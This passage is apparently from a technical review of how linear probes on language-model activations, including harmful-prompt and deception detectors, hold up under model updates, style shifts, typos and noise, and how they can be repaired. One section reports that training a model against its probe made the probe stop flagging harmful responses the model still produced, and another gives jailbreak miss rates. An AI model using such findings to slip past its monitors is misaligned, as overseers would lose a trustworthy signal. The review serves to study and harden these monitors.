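Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on four base models to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest from the 250 safe ones, then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was DeepSeek's distilled version, trained on about 800,000 samples, and the other was the developer's own chat model.

Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and unsafe ones that share their alarming words. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups, used those groups to choose the layer, and tested the probe on the eighth. The table gives averages over the eight tests and the change in AUC on OR-Bench, which was not used in training.

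| Base model (AUC) | Successor | AUC, fixed probe | AUC, refitted probe | Rotation | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | −0.010 |
| | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | +0.042 |
| | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | +0.011 |
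| | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | −0.015 |
| | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | +0.011 |

On XSTest, the fixed probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Under the Gaussian formula, this corresponds to a change in class separation of about −5% to +13%, so separation did not fall much either. On OR-Bench, the AUC changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

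The true losses could be somewhat larger than these averages. The 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the XSTest intervals are too narrow because any two tests share six of their seven training groups. The losses also varied by group. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for Llama-3.1-8B, distillation lowered the average AUC by 0.019 but lowered the AUC for prompts about historical events by 0.125.

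A probe might also transfer easily because it mostly detects the prompts' wording, which doesn't change when the model is updated. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage was only 0.03 to 0.20, so those results are weaker evidence that a representation of harmfulness itself survived the updates.

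The scores moved in a way that AUC does not measure. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. A shift of both classes towards "unsafe" would cause this increase, so some of the drift probably ran along the probe direction.

### What the rotation measures

Each angle in the table is between the difference in class means in the base model and the same difference in the successor. Tsatsos first divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without this step, a few very large coordinates dominate the angle. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine then ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group of prompts was left out.

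On XSTest, larger rotations went with less favourable changes in AUC across the eight successors (rank correlation −0.83), so Tsatsos's conclusion that the size of the rotation does not predict the change in AUC is too strong for that dataset. But all the changes lie within a range of 0.04, and on OR-Bench the correlation is only −0.07. The type of successor may also explain the XSTest pattern, because three of the four chat models rotated less than any distilled model, and refitted probes generally improved more on the chat models.

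To find out whether distillation affects harmfulness in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the 35 ways to divide the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from labelling prompts by whether they start with "How", whether they have a capitalised word after the first, and whether they are longer than the median.

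The control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. In three families the safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions for all 35 group divisions, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less. The differences in cosine were about 0.01, or roughly one degree at these angles. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

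This suggests that distillation turns many directions by similar amounts, including the one that separates safe from unsafe prompts. The 35 group divisions are weaker evidence than 35 independent ones would be, because they all combine the same eight group averages and so span at most seven dimensions. The comparison also covers only distillation. Chat training could affect the safety direction differently, because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

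### How a rotated class difference can keep its AUC

A 30° rotation of the difference between class means need not harm a fixed probe, because the angle does not show whether the original difference has shrunk. Suppose both classes have a spread of 1 in every direction and their means differ by (2, 0), so a probe on the first coordinate has a separation of 2. After an update, the means differ by (2, 1.2). The difference has rotated by 31°, but the fixed probe still has a separation of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. The update added a difference along the second coordinate, which the fixed probe does not use. A refitted probe would use both coordinates and reach a separation of 2.33, with an AUC of 0.95.

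The cos θ rule still holds in this example, because the fixed probe keeps 2/2.33, or 86%, of the separation available in the new model. But the rule compares the fixed probe with the best probe on the new model, not with the fixed probe's own earlier performance.

Something similar happened with the distilled Llama-3.1-8B. Converting its AUCs with the Gaussian formula gives a separation of 1.88 on the base model. On the distilled model, the fixed probe had a separation of 1.79 and the refitted one 2.09. The fixed probe therefore kept 95% of its original separation but reached only 86% of the refitted probe's, so refitting may help even when the old probe has lost very little. On OR-Bench, refitted probes beat fixed ones by about 0.06 AUC on two of the chat models.

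Tsatsos also found that probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, averaged over the eight tests, whereas the rule predicts 82% to 86%. The excess ranged from 6 to 16 percentage points. One explanation is that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights.

But the evidence for an excess is weak. The p-value of 0.035 is based on four numbers, one per model family, and three of the four individual intervals include zero. On the chat models, the difference was positive in two families and negative in two, with a p-value of 0.84. The refitted probes were also fitted on fewer than 450 prompts, so they may not have reached the best possible separation, which would make the fixed probes' share look larger than it was.

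A more basic problem is that the angle is between differences of means, while the probe is a logistic regression. Its best weights on the new model are w* = Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the new difference between the means and Σ the covariance within each class. Since w·Δ = wᵀΣw*, the share of the separation that a fixed probe with weights w keeps is

wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw · w*ᵀΣw*)

The fraction of the best probe's class separation that a fixed probe keeps is the correlation between the two probes' scores within a class. It equals cos θ, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors, when the spread within a class is the same in every direction, but otherwise it can be much higher or lower. For example, suppose the fixed probe has weights (1, 0) and the best probe has weights (1, 1), so θ is 45°. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within a class and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the scores have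 a correlation of 0.97, so the fixed probe keeps 97% of the separation rather than the 71% that cos θ would give.

The weight vectors of Tsatsos's fixed and refitted probes on the distilled models had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, or angles of 39° to 48°, which were larger than the angles between the class means. But two probes for the same model can be just as far apart. Logistic probes fitted to separate halves of the same English data had a cosine of only 0.52 (59°), as mentioned earlier. Correlating the scores of the fixed and refitted probes within each class would give a better idea of how much the drift had harmed the fixed probes.

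Lee and Kondor prove that if the linear probes on two models can produce the same set of scores, the representations match up to an invertible linear map once the directions that don't affect the probes' scores are removed. Reusing a fixed probe requires more, because its scores have to match without applying such a map.

### Why other studies found stale probes

In Duan's benchmark, fine-tuning often made probes stale, but the probes for refusal, the only one of its four properties that used XSTest, were stable, as in these results. In a subset of cells covering three updates, including safety training, their median loss of AUC was at most 0.01. The probes for personal information failed most often, and Tsatsos did not test that property.

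The dataset can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bakker and Louizos's XSTest probes did become less accurate after refusal training on as few as 256 examples. Distillation used thousands of times as many examples and lowered the AUC of Tsatsos's probes by about one point at most. The amount of training data therefore predicts the damage poorly, and what the update trains the model to do may matter more.

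The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Bakker and Louizos averaged over six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose layers where the classes were well separated. But when Tsatsos applied difference-of-means probes at every layer of every successor, the largest loss was only 0.030. Logistic probes might have lost more at poorly chosen layers, as Shire and Kim's did.

The choice of token could also matter. Duan formatted prompts as a chat and used the last token before the model's reply. Training a model to refuse changes how its replies begin, so it may change this token's representation more than most. Tsatsos used plain text and averaged over the last eight tokens. Applying both kinds of probe to the same model before and after refusal training would test this explanation.

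The studies also started from different types of model. Tsatsos fitted probes to base models, while the other two studies used chat models already trained to refuse. A refusal probe on a chat model may partly detect the model's preparation to refuse, which further refusal training would alter. A base model has less of that preparation to detect. None of the three studies varied the type of starting model on its own.

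In Duan's benchmark, the same probes tended to fail under different updates. Of the probes that had large drops after either LoRA or QLoRA, about three-quarters had them after both. If the failures were unrelated, the same failure rates would give an overlap of about a third. Some combinations of property and layer therefore seem vulnerable to fine-tuning in general. The drift may repeatedly affect certain directions even if it does not depend on the probe.

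### Training a model against its probe

None of the updates so far used a probe's score as a training signal. When training rewards a lower score, it pushes the representation along the probe direction, because the gradient of w·h + b with respect to h is w. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) measured how such training affects probes for harmful responses in two language models.

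When the probe stayed fixed, its average score fell for both harmful and harmless responses. The harmful average crossed the boundary, and the probe stopped flagging harmful responses even though the model still produced them. The two classes remained separable, with new linear probes reaching AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on the two models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

This is mostly the shared shift described at the start of the section, in its most damaging direction, so the probe could fail this way and still have a high AUC.

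The researchers also trained models while repeatedly refitting the probe to the changing representations. The refitted probes turned by up to about 90° from the original direction, though some of that angle may reflect ordinary variation between fits. Harmful responses became less common, and new linear probes still had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Linear probes could therefore still detect the property, but along a direction the original probe might have missed entirely.

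When a model has been trained to lower a probe's score, a low score is thus weak evidence of better behaviour. An operator needs to check the model's responses directly and test a newly fitted probe on labelled examples. These experiments ran for at most 50 training steps, so they do not show that a property would stay linearly readable under longer or stronger pressure.

### Drift in the mouse brain

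Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem, representational drift, in animals. In some brain areas, the neurons active during a familiar task change over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. A linear decoder of neural activity works like a linear probe, with one weight per neuron.

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) recorded the same neurons in five mice for up to a month. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into movement. The mice ran through a virtual maze in which a visual cue indicated whether to turn left or right. Only about 2% of the neurons carried significant information about the type of trial on every day that the team identified them.

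Even so, a linear decoder fitted on one day predicted the type of trial better than chance on later days, though its accuracy declined. The team attributes this to how individual neurons changed. Many gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only 4.7% switched to the opposite one, compared with 45% to 50% when the team shuffled the neurons' identities. A neuron that loses its preference only stops helping the decoder, while one that switches moves the decoder's score toward the wrong type of trial.

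Driscoll and colleagues suggest that much of the drift was nearly perpendicular to the decoder's direction. This would require no special mechanism, because in a space with many dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, examined this idea with recordings from four of the mice. They fitted linear decoders for position, speed and viewing angle, and measured whether drift ran along the directions in which activity changes as a mouse moves through the maze. Let m be the change in average activity between two days, C a matrix that describes these directions, and λ its largest eigenvalue. The alignment is

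φ = √(mᵀCm / (‖m‖²λ))

The team rescaled φ so that random drift scores 0 on average and drift along the leading direction scores 1.

The scores for these task-related directions averaged 0.15, with a range of 0.11 to 0.24. Random drift would exceed about 0.07 only 5% of the time. Drift was thus only weakly aligned with the task, but more so than chance would explain. (A score of 0.15 does not mean that 15% of the drift lay in these directions, and the directions are not the decoder's own weights.)

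Drift was more closely aligned with the directions in which activity already varied between trials (average score 0.36). This favours decoders that account for the covariance, as logistic regression does in the two-coordinate example.

The small task-related component was enough to make decoders fitted on a single day produce larger errors as the gap between days grew. A single decoder fitted to 7 to 10 sessions together, spread over one to two weeks, did better. It was only slightly worse than separate decoders for each day, and better than the team expected from simulations of random drift. This shows that a fairly stable direction existed, but fitting the decoder required recordings from the later days, so an experimenter with only the first day's data would not necessarily have found that direction.

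Small adjustments were enough to keep decoding accurate. When Rule and colleagues let the weights change between sessions but penalised large changes, the decoders matched the separate daily ones with changes of about 12% to 25% per session. The team also tried a simple learning rule that corrects the weights after each measurement:

w ← w + η(y − w·h − b)h

Here h is the neural activity, y is the true position, speed or angle, and η sets the size of each correction. With this rule, changing the weights by about 10% per day kept the error close to that of the decoder fitted to all sessions. A change of that size perpendicular to the weights turns them by about 6°. Under simulated random drift, the same accuracy would have required changes of 93% per day.

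The rule needs the true value of y at every step, which for a probe would mean a steady supply of labelled examples. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, tested a decoder that adapts without labels after its first day. It uses the correlations between neurons and a model of how drift usually proceeds to infer how each neuron has changed. In simulations, it worked better when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, because a large change is easier to distinguish from noise. The parietal recordings, and others from the visual cortex, contained such abrupt changes.

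Micou and O'Leary present their decoder as a best case and do not claim that the brain works this way. The numbers from mice also do not transfer directly to language models. Rule and colleagues analysed 101 to 146 neurons per mouse over several days. With that few neurons, a random movement would typically have about 9% of its length along a decoder's direction, compared with 1.6% in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. The drift in mice also built up gradually during a task they had already learned, whereas a model update can change every layer at once.

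## Does tolerance to noise carry over to new kinds of input?

A probe can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on prompts written in a different style. Independent noise leaves the class means where they were, but a change of style, length or topic can push many representations the same way. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a noise vector of length 64 typically moves a representation by about 1 along the probe direction. A shared shift of the same length that has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe direction moves every representation by 6.4 along that direction. If the shift is towards the negative side, it flips every positive prediction with a margin below 6.4.

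New inputs can also change how the classes differ. Independent noise reduces class separation only by widening the spread within each class, so it can pull AUC down towards 0.5 but no further. New inputs can bring the class means closer along the probe direction or swap their order, in which case the probe ranks the classes in reverse.

Suppose one coordinate of a representation shows whether an answer is true, and another shows whether it follows the user's instructions. In the training data, true answers usually follow the instructions and false ones usually don't. The class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 6 in the second, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Logistic regression and the difference of means both give weights proportional to (1, 3). The table compares the AUC of this probe with that of a probe using only the first coordinate.

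| Test data | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Same kind, with noise of σ = 2 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| New: both classes follow instructions equally often | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| New: the false answers follow instructions, the true ones don't | 0.00 | 0.92 |

An engineer who chose the probe that tolerates more noise would choose the one that fails on the new data. That probe has large margins because it relies mostly on instruction-following, which separates the training classes widely but has no consistent relationship with truth.

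### Probes for lies and deception

Something similar happens with real lie detectors. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception. They built three datasets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Instruction-following.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.
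- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. On Gemma 3 27B, one probe's AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.201. Independent noise could not cause such a fall, because it never lowers a working probe's expected AUC below 0.5.

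The team then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers in which truth and instructions conflict. This probe kept an AUC of at least 0.900, so the representations did contain a direction that separates true from false answers. The probe's results on the other tests are better evidence than its result on the instruction-following test, which resembles the probe's training data.

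Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data. If the scores were Gaussian, a probe that good would tolerate a lot of noise. Noise as large as the spread of scores within a class would only lower its AUC to 0.98, and lowering it to 0.6 would take noise eleven times as large as that spread. Yet the probes' performance collapsed when Kumar tested them on eight changes of writing style.

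Probes trained on varied styles did much better, with a mean AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in their training data. The models' representations therefore still contained a linearly readable signal after the style changed. The original probes missed it because nothing in their narrow training data favored directions that work across styles. The original probes were more fragile on larger models, but with varied training data, those on the 27-billion-parameter model recovered as fully as those on the 4-billion one. Kumar concludes that the pattern came from the training data, not model size.

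Kumar's other tests suggest why a wrong choice was possible. A probe restricted to one dimension reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered most of the signal. When many weak features each carry part of the information, different combinations can fit the training data almost equally well but behave differently on new data.

The recovery covers new styles, which is a narrower result than recovery on new inputs in general. Probes trained on one domain of deception still transferred poorly to others, and Kumar found that a poor choice of layer did not explain this. (Selecting components, as Yoo and Skapars did in the experiment described earlier, is one way to improve such transfer.)

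### Probes that learned the phrasing of malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that probes for malicious prompts often learn surface patterns. They trained maximum-margin classifiers on the last token's final-layer representation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from one of two other collections. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

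At a fixed threshold, the probes caught 0% to 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, both new collections. A shift in all the scores could have lowered these shares without changing how the prompts ranked. But the same probes also flagged 5% to 21% of the benign prompts in Dolly, another new collection. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a larger share of Dolly's benign prompts than of HarmBench's malicious ones, which a misplaced threshold alone does not explain.

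To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

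A simple classifier that counted single words and short word sequences, with no access to the model, was in most cases more than 95% accurate on the original collections. This supports the same explanation, because a probe could also do well on these data using only the wording.

The experiments show which features these probes used, but they don't show that the representations lack a better one. XSTest, the dataset that exposed the shortcut in these probes, also helped Tsatsos's probes avoid it. Their training data included safe prompts with alarming words, and they clearly outperformed the best text-only classifier on XSTest.

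Probes can also rely on formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated or used for real. If all the evaluation prompts look like benchmark questions and all the real-use prompts look like casual messages, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from format alone. The paper compares such probes with probes trained on data where both classes contain both formats, so that format no longer predicts the label.

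### Probes trained on short prompts

Length can defeat a probe even when the request itself stays the same. As described earlier, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed nearly every cyberattack request in very long ones, because averaging over tokens diluted the signal. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, had almost the same problem:

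| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

At their fixed thresholds, the linear and attention probes classified nearly all long prompts as benign. The linear probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the benign prompts, so it barely distinguished between them. The attention probe flagged 12% of the attacks and no benign prompts, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem without harming detection in short ones, so the activations did contain the necessary information, but this training took 22 times as much compute.

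In this failure, the linear probe tolerates noise well but detects attacks poorly. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens removes nearly all independent noise, so random noise in the activations would hardly change the probe's scores on long prompts, but an attack hardly changes them either.

Performance on short attacks also poorly predicted how the probes would handle other changes. The linear and attention probes differed by less than 4 percentage points on ordinary short attacks. But when Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks, which rewrite a prompt to get past a model's safeguards, the linear probe missed 70% and the attention probe missed 2.4%.

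### Typing errors

The change in a representation can also shrink within a few words. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the effect of hitting a neighbouring key by mistake. In three models, this rotated the representation of the mistyped token by an average of 43° to 56°. A large change is expected there because the model receives a different token. About ten tokens later, the rotation was below 15% of its original size.

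The effect of a typo on a probe depends on which token the probe reads. David and colleagues used a linear probe for malicious prompts that reads the token at the end of the user's message. One mistyped letter ten tokens earlier rotated the representation the probe reads by only 4.7°, while replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. With an average of 3.3 small errors per message, many of them near the end, AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, and the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

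Tolerance to one pattern of errors did not carry over to another. With the errors above, a small neural network that averages over the whole message lost 0.3 percentage points of detection, while the linear probe lost 12. With a typing error in every second word, the network lost 16.8 points and the linear probe lost 6.9.

New datasets reduced class separation more than typing errors did. When the team left whole datasets out of training, AUC on those datasets was 0.81 to 0.92 across five types of probe, even without typing errors. Under the Gaussian formula, typing errors reduced the linear probe's class separation by about 15%, while a drop in AUC from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 corresponds to a reduction of 50% to 70%.

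These results deserve little weight because they come from the lab of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and the team tested the probes on only one layer of one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a noise test can tell an operator

Adding noise to stored representations shows how close the tested examples lie to the probe's decision boundary. This helps predict the effect of rounding or other numerical errors, provided the noise resembles them in size and direction. It can also reveal margins so small that a slight shift along the probe's direction would flip many predictions. But tolerance to noise doesn't show where new inputs will lie or whether the classes will still differ in the same way.

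Earlier research on image classifiers reached a similar conclusion. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes often differs from robustness to natural ones. A network that handles artificially altered photographs well may do no better than other networks on photographs from a new source.

Testing a probe on more data of the kind it was trained on does not show how well it will handle new kinds. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes, not all of them linear, to predict whether a model's answers are correct. They scored each probe on how well it identified unreliable answers, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on middle-layer representations and one on attention patterns both scored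 0.63 on the kind of data they were trained on. When the training data came from other tasks, the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 and the attention probe scored −0.27. The probability the model gave to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57.

Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes still worked well on each kind of data when trained on that same kind. As in Kumar's experiment, the representations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

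An operator who expects a particular kind of change, such as a new writing style, can test for it directly by rewriting labelled prompts in that style, running both versions through the model, and computing the change in score, w·δ, for each pair. As with a model update, if the average change is the same in both classes, only the threshold is at risk, but if it differs, the ranking is at risk too. A test with independent, zero-mean noise can't reveal either problem because both averages are zero by construction.

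For new inputs without such pairs, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, fit a second probe to labelled examples of the new data and correlate the two probes' scores on those examples. Across 24 datasets and three models, this correlation predicted the old probe's AUC almost linearly, with an R² of at least 0.93. The ordinary cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was much less reliable, with an R² as low as 0.06, because it also counts differences in directions where the new data hardly vary. An operator who has labels for the new inputs can measure the old probe's AUC directly, so the correlation is more useful for explaining a failure than for detecting one.

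## How can a probe be made more stable, or repaired?

An engineer can fit a probe to tolerate shifts in the representations, or adjust the probe after a shift has happened. Both approaches require some idea of the kind of shift, because a probe that tolerates one kind can be fragile under another.

### Why penalising long weights widens margins

Rescaling a finished probe leaves its margins unchanged, so a penalty on the length of w only helps because it acts during fitting, where it changes which direction wins. If mᵢ is again the signed margin of example i, the example's logistic loss is

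log(1 + exp(−‖w‖mᵢ))

If the penalty holds ‖w‖ at R, the fit can lower the loss only by finding a boundary with larger margins. Under a weak penalty, R is large and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, so on separable data the fit approaches the maximum-margin direction. Under a strong penalty, R is small and the loss on example i is roughly log 2 − ½Rmᵢ, where mᵢ is its margin, so the fit maximises the average margin. With classes of equal size, this gives the difference of means. Alpman and Altun (2026) point out the same limit in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*.

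Useful penalties can be much stronger than software defaults. Shire and Kim chose the penalty by validation AUC and got C = 0.001 or 0.003 for every model, compared with their software's default of C = 1 (a smaller C means a stronger penalty). The probes mentioned earlier whose AUC fell by up to 0.157 after an update used that default.

### Worst-case movements and noisy training data

A support vector machine charges each example max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)), where yᵢ is +1 or −1. An example costs nothing once it is on the correct side with a margin of at least 1/‖w‖, so a shorter w demands a wider margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that penalising ‖w‖ is the same as preparing for an adversary. Suppose the adversary can move the training examples by a total distance of c. The worst total loss it can cause is

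c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))

The proof uses the fact that if no boundary separates the classes, every boundary leaves at least one example on the wrong side, and that example already has a loss. Using the whole budget on that example raises its loss by c‖w‖, and splitting the budget among several examples never raises the total loss by more.

The result has three conditions:

- The classes must overlap. On separable data, the adversary may waste part of its budget on examples that have no loss yet, and the formula is only an upper bound. This matters for probes, which often have more coordinates than training examples.
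- The budget is shared. If every one of n examples could move by c, the matching penalty could be up to n times as large.
- The adversary can move examples equally far in every direction. If some directions are more likely than others, a different penalty fits better.

(The usual support vector machine penalises ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖. This changes the strength of penalty needed for a given solution, but not which solutions are possible.)

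Random noise leads to a similar penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little noise to a network's training inputs has the same effect as penalising the squared slope of its output. The noise has to be small, average to zero, and be uncorrelated between coordinates. For a linear probe with squared error, the calculation takes one line, because the terms that are linear in the noise average out:

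average of (y − w·(h + η) − b)² = (y − w·h − b)² + σ²‖w‖²

In this case the equivalence is exact even for large noise, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes for linear regression. For logistic regression it is only approximate, and the penalty becomes ½σ²‖w‖² times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability the probe gives to the positive class. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the probe is 99% sure, so noise on confidently classified examples adds almost nothing to the penalty.

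This approximation is badly wrong when the noise is large. If a correctly classified example has a score of 5 and the noise changes that score with a standard deviation of 5, the formula predicts that the average loss rises by 0.08, but it rises by about 0.49. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) criticises the same approximation for dropout, which randomly sets coordinates to zero, because the underlying series diverges. Fitting the probe on noisy copies of the representations avoids the approximation.

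### The cost of protecting every direction equally

With squared error, training on noise of level σ gives the probe direction

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Δ

where Σ is again the covariance within a class and Δ the difference between the class means. This is the formula that Sadeghi and Becker used, with σ² in place of λ, so as σ grows the direction turns towards the difference of means, away from accurate directions with little variance. For the earlier two-coordinate classes, the AUCs are:

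| Trained for noise of | Angle from the difference of means | AUC without noise | AUC at σ = 1 | AUC at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56° | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 37° | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 17° | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Very large σ | 0° | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Preparing for noise of σ = 1 costs 0.04 AUC if the noise never comes and gains 0.03 if it does.

Protecting a probe against worst-case perturbations leads to the same directions as training it for noise. *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the best linear classifier against perturbations of length up to ε as Σ⁻¹(½Δ − z), where z is the perturbation within that limit that brings the two classes closest together. Solving for z shows that the classifier's direction is again (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Δ, with a σ that grows with ε. In the example, the direction trained for noise of σ = 1 is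 also the best one against worst-case perturbations of length 0.45.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be milder on real data. Ko and colleagues used synthetic data to choose ε for robust linear classifiers on an image network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.1% and accuracy under attack by 2.7%.

An engineer who knows the covariance of the expected movement, Σ_η, can use it in place of σ²I in the formula. The probe then gives up accuracy only to guard against movement in directions where it occurs. The engineer could estimate Σ_η by comparing representations of the same prompts in two number formats, or before and after an earlier update.

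### Whitening has the opposite effect

A penalty on ‖w‖ also makes a probe rely more on high-variance features, which can be a disadvantage on new inputs. In the earlier example of two equally informative coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, the second needs a weight 20 times as large to have the same effect, and that weight adds 400 times as much to a squared penalty.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this preference by whitening the representations before fitting, which makes all directions equally variable and uncorrelated. Standardising each coordinate does not achieve this, because the coordinates stay correlated. They also adjust the estimated variances, because whitening would otherwise greatly enlarge directions that hardly vary in the training sample.

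Holstege and colleagues tested probes on image networks and BERT, using data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the label. In Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words correlate with one label. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and may even be needed for the task.

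Whitening helps when the misleading feature has large variance, but makes the probe more sensitive to noise of equal size in every direction. In the two-coordinate example, whitening followed by a strong penalty gives the direction in the first row of the table, which has the highest AUC without noise and the lowest at σ = 2.

The difference of means did slightly better in tests on reworded inputs. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* fitted both kinds of probe on medical facts in textbook language. In the style labelled "note", the difference of means had a higher AUC in all four models, by 0.07 on average, but the two probes' AUCs were close in every other style.

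Which tokens a probe uses can matter more than how its weights were chosen. In the typing-error experiment by David and colleagues, more complex classifiers on a single token were no more robust than the linear probe. Averaging the last 16 tokens reduced the linear probe's drop in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.9, and from 6.9 to 4.5 with an error in every second word. Stacey and colleagues likewise found that using a more complex classifier did little to improve robustness to new data, although linear probes could be substantially less robust than the other classifiers, depending on how they were trained.

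### Four repairs, from cheap to expensive

Once the representations have moved, the right repair depends on what the movement did to the scores.

| Repair | What it needs | Drift it can cure |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Benign prompts | A shift or scaling of the scores that leaves the ranking intact |
| Map new representations back to the old coordinates | Unlabelled prompts, with representations from both models | Rotation, or another nearly linear change shared by all inputs |
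| Refit with a few labels | Tens of labelled prompts | Errors along a few directions that the map leaves behind |
| Refit fully | Hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts | Any drift that leaves the property linearly readable |

An operator can reset a probe's threshold by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and choosing the score that the desired share of them exceeds. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. They tested it in nine comparisons, in eight of which the old threshold had at least doubled the false-alarm rate. In all nine, the new threshold returned the average rate on other benign prompts to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

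A single reset is less precise than these averages. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so the true rate typically misses the target by about a third of its value. With 5,000 prompts, it typically misses by 14%.

The benign prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble real traffic. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. It flagged 27% of XSTest's safe but alarming prompts, even for probes trained on the same model. A threshold set on half of the XSTest safe prompts flagged about 5% of the other half.

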